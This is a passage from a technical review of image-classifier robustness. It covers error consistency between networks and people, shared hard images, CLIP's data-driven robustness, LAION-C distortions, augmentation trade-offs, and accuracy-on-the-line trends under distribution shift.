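Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people on line drawings, silhouettes and the pictures with conflicting shape and texture from the 2018 experiment. In all three tests, pairs of networks had more consistent errors than pairs of people. The highest kappa between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, despite their different designs and very different depths.

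Agreement between networks and people was much lower. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the brain's visual system, had a similarly low kappa with people (0.066) but a kappa of 0.711 with ResNet-50. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that networks probably use similar strategies to one another and very different ones from people.

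The low kappa of 0.068 mainly reflects the finding that ResNet-50 follows texture where people follow shape. The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the shape, and on average people gave such an answer 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa could not have been much above 0.12. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks had similar accuracy, a large gap remained. But that comparison used only two people, and at an accuracy of about 96% there were few errors to compare.

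Even when kappa is calculated on suitable images, it can be imprecise. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing test images at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating kappa. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval, which in their simulations was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier and an accuracy of about 75%, since kappa becomes unstable when a classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

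They applied the same method to an influential 2021 benchmark that compares 52 models with people on altered pictures. People's errors were still more consistent with other people's than with models'. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The overall ranking was fairly stable. Its average rank correlation with the recalculated rankings was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. Large differences between models are therefore probably real, but small ones are not worth interpreting. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, the best model was clear, but any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second.

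### Photographs that nearly every model gets right or wrong

High agreement between networks could come from the networks or from the photographs. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, examined this by training 13 networks, mostly variants of ResNet-18, and changing one thing at a time, such as the design, the learning rate or the order of the training pictures. Kappa was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the design reduced agreement no more than tiny random differences in the hardware's calculations did.

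All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the ImageNet validation photographs and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%. If every photograph had been equally hard and the errors unrelated, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the photographs and wrong on almost none. The pattern was similar for 11 very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a network that can use only small patches of the picture. Nearly all of them were right on 46.0% of the photographs and nearly all were wrong on 11.5%.

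Meding and colleagues then removed the photographs on which the models gave uniform results. Kappa fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs of models. They concluded that the mixture of very easy and very hard photographs produces the high agreement and hides differences between models.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the photographs to remove were chosen based on where the same models agreed. Removing them has to lower agreement. For two typical networks among the 13, each 69% accurate and with a kappa of 0.7 between them, the reported percentages imply that the removal alone would lower kappa to about 0.3. A fairer test would use one group of models to choose the photographs and another to measure kappa. Even then, the result would show which photographs account for the agreement, but not why every model fails on a given photograph.

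Wrong labels are one reason different models fail on the same images. Meding and colleagues found that wrong labels explained only a small part of this overlap, but they used an automatic tool to detect them. In Guo's later study, annotators reached a conclusion on some of the photographs that every classifier misclassified, and most of those had wrong labels. The proportion should be lower among the photographs that Meding and colleagues called impossible, because that set is about three times as large and includes failures of weaker models. It is still probably higher than the share the automatic tool detected.

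Meding and colleagues also asked people without experience in machine learning which of two photographs would be easier for a network. The participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the difficulty must be visible to people. This fits the idea that the pictures themselves are hard but doesn't establish it, because a person might recognise a half-hidden dog immediately and still guess that a network would miss it. To separate hard pictures from weaknesses peculiar to models, people would have to name the objects in the pictures.

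### Ten models and one pair of crops

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) shows, with a very different kind of image, how a shared error can come from the data. It tested ten models, ranging from older statistical methods to transformers and state-space models, on Salinas, an aerial image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths of light for every pixel. The models had to assign each pixel to one of 16 types of land cover.

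Researchers usually choose the training and test pixels at random from the same fields, so many test pixels lie next to a training pixel and look almost identical to it. Faghih and colleagues kept the two sets apart. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, or 4.5% of the 39,191 test pixels. All ten models misclassified 1,156 of these in each of five runs with different random starting points.

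The number of pixels fell as the number of models that misclassified them increased to six, but it rose again at nine and ten. If the models had failed independently, it would have fallen steadily, so there was a distinct core of pixels that almost no model classified correctly. Of the 17,790 wrong answers in this core, 83% were "grapes untrained" pixels (class 8 in the Salinas data) classified as "vineyard untrained" (class 15).

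Faghih and colleagues attribute the errors to the similar spectra of the two classes. Nearby pixels cannot explain the confusion, because the two crops are never close enough to appear in the same input. The core errors therefore seem to come more from a hard or poorly defined distinction between the crops than from a weakness in how ten unrelated designs process images.

The shared core had 35 times as many errors from class 8 to class 15 as the other way round. If the two crops simply looked alike, models should often confuse them in both directions. All ten models learned from the same training areas, so perhaps the grapes there looked different from some of the grapes in the test areas, which happened to resemble the vineyard. Faghih and colleagues used only one split of one scene into training and test areas, so a repeat with other training areas would help to distinguish the two explanations.

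Most of the 209 models in the ImageNet-X comparison learned from the same ImageNet photographs and labels. Models with different designs can therefore share errors caused by gaps or wrong labels in that data.

### What people get wrong on the same images

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 models with people on 14 types of distortion, including blur, noise and reduced contrast. They grouped the pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy, so that they could compare blur with noise that was equally hard for people. ImageNet-C instead uses AlexNet as its standard of difficulty.

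When a distortion was mild, people tended to fail on the same pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that those pictures were already ambiguous and that slight distortion was enough to make them unclear. Under severe distortion, people's errors varied more from person to person. At the most extreme levels, people were only guessing, so shared failures by models at those levels are not evidence of a weakness specific to models.

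Almost every model's errors were less consistent with people's errors than people's were with one another's, even under mild distortion. If image difficulty alone caused errors, models and people should have failed on much the same images. The difference suggests that models have some weaknesses of their own, though differences in accuracy could account for part of it, since they limit kappa here too.

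Reduced contrast is the distortion most like fog. People agreed unusually closely on which low-contrast pictures they could recognise, even when the task was difficult. If fog has the same effect, many of the foggy pictures that fool several classifiers may be hard for people too. This is a guess, because reduced contrast fades the whole picture evenly and fog does not.

Convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but less like people's under severe distortion. Models trained on both pictures and text did comparatively well in both cases. As in CNS-Bench, the ranking depended on the severity of the change, which is further evidence against a single shared profile of weaknesses. Only four people saw each condition, and the data come from the benchmark that Klein and colleagues had found too noisy to separate similar models, so the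 comparison between broad families is more credible than the position of any one model.

Under mild distortion, several models chose the same wrong label as people almost as often as other people did. Some pictures evidently lead both people and models to a particular wrong answer. However, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, found that people and models differed in their overall pattern of confusions, using about 83,000 human answers and 12 types of distortion.

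Confusion between two classes is imbalanced if it is more common in one direction, such as when dogs are mistaken for cats more often than cats for dogs. People had at least a slight imbalance in 71% of the possible pairs of classes, compared with 54% for networks. These imbalances averaged 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. Under distortion, networks tended to assign many different objects to a few labels, which varied with the type of distortion.

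The first of these differences is less secure because even a tiny imbalance counts, so the share of pairs depends on how many answers there are. The second is more convincing because every person had a much smaller average imbalance than the ordinary convolutional networks. Fifteen newer models also had stronger imbalances than people, and so did the ones that rank as most human-like on error consistency. Hard pictures alone would not explain why people and networks distribute their mistakes so differently. This is some of the better evidence for weaknesses that networks share, although it concerns blur, noise and similar distortions rather than edited scenes.

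Song and colleagues could apply these methods to their 21,500 edited photographs. For each pair of models, they would select the photographs that both classified correctly before the edit, then calculate kappa for the answers after it. This selection would remove most errors that existed before the edit, including many caused by bad labels, and would leave far more than 1,000 photographs. A high kappa would show that the same edited photographs cause harmful flips in both models. Having people label a sample of those photographs would then show whether the models share a weakness that people do not have, or whether the edits made the photographs too hard for people as well.

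## Whether different training removes the weaknesses

Comparing trained models can show that they fail on the same images but seldom why, because two models usually differ in several ways. Training experiments can separate the possible causes. If classifiers share a weakness because they learned from the same photographs, training on new ones should reduce it. If the weakness comes from the design of the networks, a new design should help even when the photographs stay the same. If the images are simply hard, neither change will make much difference.

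Changing only a network's design seems to do little to remove the weaknesses. The edits found by Song and colleagues caused errors in every design they tested, and Meding and colleagues found that a new design changed a network's errors no more than random variation did.

Shared training data is a more likely cause. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) analyses ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to certain labels. It argues that such a pattern can act like a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker hides in training data to force a particular answer, even though nobody planted the pattern. Any network trained on ImageNet could learn the same trigger, whatever its design.

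### The source of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models. It also did unusually well on sketches and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from random viewpoints against random backgrounds. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the reason for these results was unclear.

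Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training rule that rewards a network for matching each picture with its own text. They compared models by effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift above what clean accuracy predicts. (The next section explains this measure.)

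To isolate the effect of text, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with this text as captions and another of the same design with the usual class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both networks performed about as well as expected from their ImageNet accuracy, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Giving the caption-trained network CLIP's text component raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

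Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the web pictures and discarding most of the text. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million Flickr photographs. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, by having it match differently altered copies of the same photograph. They then trained it on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label.

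| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's method, with all the text | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then simple labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two networks had similar effective robustness, and both had more than networks trained on ImageNet. The other possible causes explained little of the difference. Changing the text prompts affected effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses did, and networks trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss showed almost no effective robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so dataset size alone cannot explain the difference.

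These experiments are good evidence that the source of the pictures matters more than the text, but weaker evidence about which property of the pictures helps. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web pictures, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in other ways too. The networks were also inaccurate. The one trained on captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison depends on the same trend holding at much higher accuracies. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's differences made it so robust.

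The CNS-Bench results fit the explanation based on data, since strong changes harmed CLIP much less than an ordinary vision transformer of the same size. But CLIP had helped to filter the pictures, which may have inflated its results. CLIP also lost a lot of accuracy when Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to move objects to new settings.

### Distortions that web pictures do not contain

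Training on web data may help because the data include the changes that researchers later test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web pictures, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found pictures with noise, blur, compression and bad weather. A model trained on such a collection may handle blur well because it has seen many blurred pictures. That is useful for classifying blurred photographs, but it doesn't show how the model will handle kinds of changes it hasn't seen.

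LAION-C therefore uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours, and another imitates a digital glitch by shifting strips of the picture and its colour channels. The others redraw the picture in short vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs ("stickers"), or brighten and darken alternate squares of a grid. Each distortion has five intensities. Models must sort 4,368 ImageNet photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class.

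They tested 58 vision models, two chat models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives ordinary ImageNet accuracy, then accuracy on LAION-C overall and on three of its distortions, averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would score about 6% on LAION-C.

| | ImageNet | LAION-C | Mosaic | Glitch | Bright and dark squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large transformer | 89.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
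| ViT-H, first trained as CLIP on LAION | 88.6% | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, first trained as CLIP on LAION | 88.6% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| ViT-B/16, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 85.5% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/32, first trained as CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 54.0% |
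| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Best person | Not tested | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | Not tested | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 53.1% |

Difficulty alone does not explain the errors in the last column. ResNet-50 fails on most of the pictures with bright and dark squares, and the average person fails on almost half, but EVA-G gets nearly all of them right, so the pictures still contain enough information to classify them. On the mosaics, the best models score about the same as the average person, so difficulty may explain more of the errors there.

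The models also give some evidence about the effect of model design. ViT-H is a transformer and ConvNeXt-XXL is a convolutional network, but both were first trained with CLIP's method on LAION pictures, and they have the same ImageNet accuracy. Their overall scores on LAION-C differ by only 2.5 points. Their scores on the bright and dark squares differ by about 11 points, so design, or a difference in later training, may still matter for particular distortions.

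The two ViT-B networks have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the one first trained on web pictures scored 10.7 points lower on LAION-C. The networks process patches of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result counts against the idea that training on a huge and varied collection makes a network robust to everything.

It is harder to establish that the distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point to the models' low scores, but these are partly a result of the design, because the highest intensities were set so that either people or a ViT-B model would be reduced to guessing. They also compared the collections statistically and found that LAION-C is further from LAION (a distance of about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). This is better evidence, although it relies on how a CLIP model represents pictures.

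In a further experiment, they fine-tuned ViT-H (continued its training on new examples) using more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
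| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| No distortion | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% even at the highest intensity of vertical lines. New training data can therefore remove most of a severe weakness while only slightly reducing accuracy on clean images, at least when the training and test distortions are identical.

Li and colleagues suspect that the repaired network recognises objects by features that people wouldn't use. They also suggest that some models do well on the sticker test by using the visible background, since the strongest setting covers about 92% of the object. If so, a model could improve on this test by relying more on backgrounds, which would make it more vulnerable to an edit that places the object against a different background.

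### Altering the training pictures

An easier way to change the data is augmentation, which alters training pictures at random but keeps their labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested three common kinds by training ResNet-50 many times. They varied only the strength of the augmentation and the random starting point, keeping the training method, training length and picture order the same. They then measured how the error ratio for each ImageNet-X factor changed.

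| Augmentation | Factors that improved | Factors that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | Pose, partial views, pattern | Subcategory |
| Colour jitter | Colour, brightness | Pose |
| Blur | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

Some of the improvements are easy to explain. A cropped picture often shows only part of an object, and blur removes fine texture, so the network has to learn from other cues. The side effects are more surprising. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that every augmentation they tried helped with some factors and harmed others. They are not consistent about cropping, which they also describe as making networks more sensitive to small objects and new backgrounds.

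That conclusion may be too strong, because an error ratio divides a group's error rate by the overall rate. Suppose a test has 100 photographs with unusual colours and 100 with unusual poses, and a network misclassifies 30 of each. Both error ratios are 1. If colour jitter then reduces the colour errors to 20 and leaves the pose errors at 30, the overall error rate falls from 30% to 25%. The ratio for colour falls to 0.8 and the ratio for pose rises to 1.2, which makes pose appear to have got worse even though the number of pose errors hasn't changed.

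Some of the side effects could come from this arithmetic alone, because when the ratio falls for a large group, it has to rise somewhere else. Plain error rates for each factor would show whether colour jitter makes networks worse at unusual poses or just doesn't help with them.

### Whether training on one change helps with another

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on one kind of change often helps networks handle another that was not in the training data, provided that the two look alike. In one experiment, none of the networks trained on blurred pictures. Those trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each picture still became much better at handling motion blur, because the overlaid copies look blurred. Networks trained on colour changes did not improve on motion blur.

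To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each change t by its average effect on a network's internal representation of a picture:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, just before it scores the labels. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among 100,000 random samples of the augmentation. This measure uses the nearest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. A network trained with impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) in some of its pictures coped well with that noise unless the share of noisy pictures was almost zero.

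They trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error rate (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This raised the possibility that popular augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C because they happened to resemble its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore built 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted their strength so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both sets. The table shows how much each method reduced the error rate on each set.

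| Training method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| AugMix | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, and almost all of its benefit disappeared on the new corruptions. AugMix, which combines several simple operations, kept more than half of its benefit. The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general, because five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on them.

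Behind the averages, the gains differ widely between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error rate by 31 points on one kind of regular noise but by only about 2 on dark sparkles. With so few corruptions in a test, adding or removing one or two can change which method looks best.

Training probably helps with edited scenes, too, only when the edits look like the changes used in training. Training on snowfall might help with sleet or a dust storm, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a wicker rocking chair. Networks adversarially trained with pixel noise were no better protected against Song and colleagues' edits, which fits this pattern. However, Mintun and colleagues studied only changes that leave the content of the scene alone. A new background changes that content, so their distance may not predict much about it.

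Augmentation is still one of the main ways to make networks robust to corruption, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). The paper also finds that features which withstand noise and fog become scarcer in a network's deeper layers. This suggests developers may also need to change what happens inside the network, but it doesn't show whether the training data or the network's design causes the scarcity.

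### Training against a learned change

Nobody has a simple formula for turning a picture of a sunny street into a snowy one. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) instead train a generator on clear pictures and snowy ones, which don't have to show the same scenes. The generator learns to separate what a picture shows from conditions such as snow, and can then add snow to a clear picture.

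They write the generator as G(x, δ), where x is the original picture and δ is a list of eight numbers that controls the result. One setting may add a dusting of snow and another a blizzard. The classifier then trains to solve

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w)]

Here y is the correct label, w is all the adjustable numbers in the classifier, and the loss measures how badly the classifier does on a picture. Suppose three settings of snow on a picture of a stop sign give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Training uses the picture with a loss of 0.9 and adjusts w to reduce that loss. After many such steps, the classifier should do reasonably well even under the worst snow the generator can produce.

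Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which G only adds a small amount of noise, so G(x, δ) = x + δ. Robey and colleagues search for the version of a picture on which the classifier does worst, as Song and colleagues do, but then use it to correct the classifier.

Finding the exact worst setting is too difficult, so the researchers tried three approximations. One tries several random settings and keeps the most harmful. Another follows the classifier's gradients towards a more harmful setting. The simplest trains on several random settings without choosing between them.

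Robey and colleagues then tested whether a change learned from one dataset could repair a classifier for another. Their generator learned to add snow from ordinary and snowy ImageNet pictures. They used it to add snow to clear pictures of traffic signs, trained a classifier on the results, and tested the classifier on snowy signs.

| Training of the traffic-sign classifier | Accuracy on snowy signs |
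|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% |
| Adversarial, with pixel noise | 53.0% |
| With snow learned from ImageNet pictures | 59.4% to 62.2% |
| With snow learned from traffic signs | 72.3% to 74.5% |

Across the three approximations, snow learned from the other dataset gave between a third and a half of the improvement that snow learned from the signs themselves gave. A transformation can therefore be reused to repair a classifier as well as to attack it, although much of the benefit is lost. Other changes carried over better. A generator that learned brightness from one set of traffic signs raised accuracy on another set from 47.6% to as much as 73.0%.

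The learned changes also carried over to new classes. Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten ImageNet classes and used them to train a classifier for 50 others. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% on snowy pictures and from 8.7% to 24.6% on foggy ones. They also report that their method usually beat AugMix, but something probably went wrong in that comparison, because AugMix scored below the 2% expected from guessing on three of the five changes.

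Repairs can be combined, which matters because Song and colleagues' most harmful instructions often combine several edits. Robey and colleagues passed pictures through two generators in turn, then tested the classifier on pictures with both changes. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.3% on pictures with higher brightness and snow, and from 8.4% to 23.2% on pictures with altered contrast and fog.

Classifiers trained on the generator's pictures improved as those pictures became more realistic. Early in its training, the generator produced little more than noise, and a classifier trained on that output did no better than an ordinary one. An image editor that damages objects would presumably make a poor training tool for the same reason.

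The snow in both datasets used for the reuse test was probably artificial. ImageNet-C's snow is generated by software, and the traffic-sign dataset shows the same picture with several amounts of snow, which would be very hard to capture with a camera. The test also measured accuracy only on snowy signs, so it doesn't show whether the classifier became worse at clear ones. Robey (2024) later included the method as a chapter in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which again includes a test of reusing learned changes on new datasets.

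### The experiment that is still needed

Song and colleagues leave training on their discovered edits to future work. That experiment would show whether training can remove the weaknesses their instructions describe, and how widely each repair applies.

The first step would be to divide the instructions into a training group and a test group. Instructions that mean nearly the same thing, such as "heavy snowfall" and "thick falling snow", should go into the same group, or the test will include changes almost identical to those used in training. One type of transformation should be left out of training altogether. For example, the classifier could be trained on background and weather edits, with material edits used only in the test.

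The researchers would also need new pictures for training, because the 21,500 photographs they have already edited belong to the validation set, and training on those would spoil the later test of clean accuracy. People should check a sample of the new edits, because training on a picture that is still labeled "rocking chair" but no longer shows one would teach the classifier to use that label wrongly.

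Several copies of the same classifier would then train for equally long on different pictures:

- unedited photographs
- photographs that the editor processed without being asked to change anything
- photographs with random plausible edits
- photographs with the discovered edits

The second group shows how much of the improvement comes from getting used to the traces the editor leaves. The third shows whether the search helps, since randomly chosen edits, such as snow or beaches, might repair the classifier just as well. The experiment would test each copy on new photographs edited with the training instructions, the test instructions and the unused transformation type, and on unedited photographs. Testing on real photographs of snow and unusual settings would also be valuable, because a classifier could learn to ignore one editor's snow and still fail in a real snowstorm.

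| Result for the copy trained on discovered edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It improves only on the training instructions | It has learned a few particular effects |
| It also improves on new instructions of the same types | The instructions share a weakness that training can reduce |
| It also improves on the unused type | It relies less on settings and surfaces in general |
| It improves no more than the copy trained on random edits | Varied pictures help, and the search adds little |
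| It hardly improves at all | The edits may hide the object, or the network may be unable to learn the distinction |

These improvements count as repairs only if clean accuracy stays about the same. Choosing between the last row's two explanations would require people's answers on the same pictures.

Finally, the researchers should run the search again on each retrained copy, with the same photographs and 100-query limit. A classifier that has learned to handle snow may now fail when the scene moves to a desert, and a fixed set of test instructions could miss this. They should also record how often the first edit succeeds, because the overall success rate could stay high even if the average edit had become much less harmful.

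## What benchmark accuracy says about robustness

Developers usually compare image classifiers by clean accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which Volkov and colleagues describe as still the most widely reported measure in visual recognition. Despite the failures described in earlier sections, this figure is of some use as a guide to robustness. On many sets of new photographs, classifiers with higher clean accuracy also do better, and by a predictable amount.

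### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to build the ImageNet validation set. They collected photographs of about the same age from the original source, Flickr, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. Every classifier they tested did worse on the resulting set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNetV2, than on the original.

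| Classifier | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance cannot explain losses this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point. Another possible cause was the repeated use of the old test set. Researchers had tuned their networks on it for years, so the newer networks might have been fitted to those particular photographs. Improvements on the old set should then have produced smaller improvements on the new one. Instead, the results followed this line:

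accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were harder because of small differences in how people selected them. To test this, they built two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that more workers had accepted as examples of their class.

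| Average share of workers who accepted each photograph | Average change from the original test, in points |
|---|---|
| 73% (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, yet the selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested was about the same size, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. The classifiers' results stayed close to a straight line on all three sets, so the selection rule affected their ranking much less.

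### The trend across other shifts

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from random viewpoints. Among 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, clean accuracy accounted for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. Clean accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years and 99% on CIFAR-10 pictures with computer-generated fog. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures changed both its clean accuracy and its accuracy on the altered data, but the relationship between the two stayed the same.

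The lines fit best on a probit scale, which stretches the differences between accuracies near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Each photograph has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

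accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier if the variance stays the same. Lowering it by 0.35 reduces accuracy from 80% to about 69%, or from 70% to about 57%. These drops are close to the actual ones on ImageNetV2.

The classifiers in this model differ only in skill, and none has a specific weakness. General difficulty would still produce a regular trend, so such a trend doesn't by itself indicate a shared weakness to snow or unusual backgrounds.

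Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the trend by shared errors instead. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted the photographs that only the less accurate model classified correctly. Such photographs made up less than 9% of the total for every pair, and less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. The more accurate model therefore got most of the same photographs right as the weaker one, along with some that the weaker one got wrong.

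Suppose three models classify 60, 70 and 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and each better model is right on every photograph that the weaker ones classify correctly. Mania and Sra prove that the accuracies of such models stay close to a line as long as the mix of photographs doesn't change too much. A drastic change may move them off the line. For example, if the number of photographs that only the two better models can classify rises from 10 to 40, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%. Ordinary new photographs seldom change the mix that much, but a search that keeps only harmful edits might.

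### Accuracy above the trend

A high score on a shifted test set may only mean that a model is accurate in general. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the trend predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

The prediction comes from models with ordinary training and no special method for robustness. The table applies the ImageNetV2 line to two hypothetical models.

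| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| Predicted accuracy | 57.5% | 68.6% |
| Effective robustness | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.836 | 0.845 |

K has the higher effective robustness, but L is the better choice for anyone who only wants correct labels on such photographs. Taori and colleagues found a similar conflict in adversarially trained networks. On a test that uses the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

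Some recent work uses "effective robustness" to mean the ratio in the last row, including Ponnock's *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), which warns readers about the difference. L is the more robust model by this ratio. The two definitions also gave opposite results in Ponnock's experiments with small vision transformers, where longer training raised the ratio but reduced effective robustness in the original sense.

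Even under its original definition, effective robustness depends on the shape of the baseline. Recht and colleagues tested an older method, Fisher vectors, which scored 35.1% on the original test and 24.1% on ImageNetV2. Their straight-line fit predicts 18.8% on ImageNetV2, so the method's effective robustness would be more than 5 points. A line on the probit scale through the results for AlexNet and PNASNet predicts about 25%, so its effective robustness would be slightly negative. Taori and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fitting their baseline on a scale similar to the probit.

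### Exceptions to the trend

One of the clearest exceptions in Miller and colleagues' comparison is detecting tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 was another exception. Clean accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images, but for 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

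*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that models with higher clean accuracy can do worse under a shift if they memorise wrong training labels and the data contain irrelevant features. ImageNet also has many wrong labels, but models with higher clean accuracy on it clearly tend to do better under shifts, so this result mainly matters for other datasets.

Training on more varied data can raise a model's accuracy above the trend. In Taori and colleagues' tests, the gains on ImageNetV2 were at most about 2 points among the more accurate models, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, the largest gain was 29 points.

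CLIP and later models trained on web images do much better on several older tests, including ImageNet-A. But they make errors on some LAION-C distortions, so high accuracy on the older tests doesn't guarantee high accuracy under unfamiliar changes.

In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, the trend appears when the shift is chosen independently of the models. It can fail when someone uses knowledge of the models to choose the shift, as in a search for harmful edits.

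### A ranking does not set a minimum

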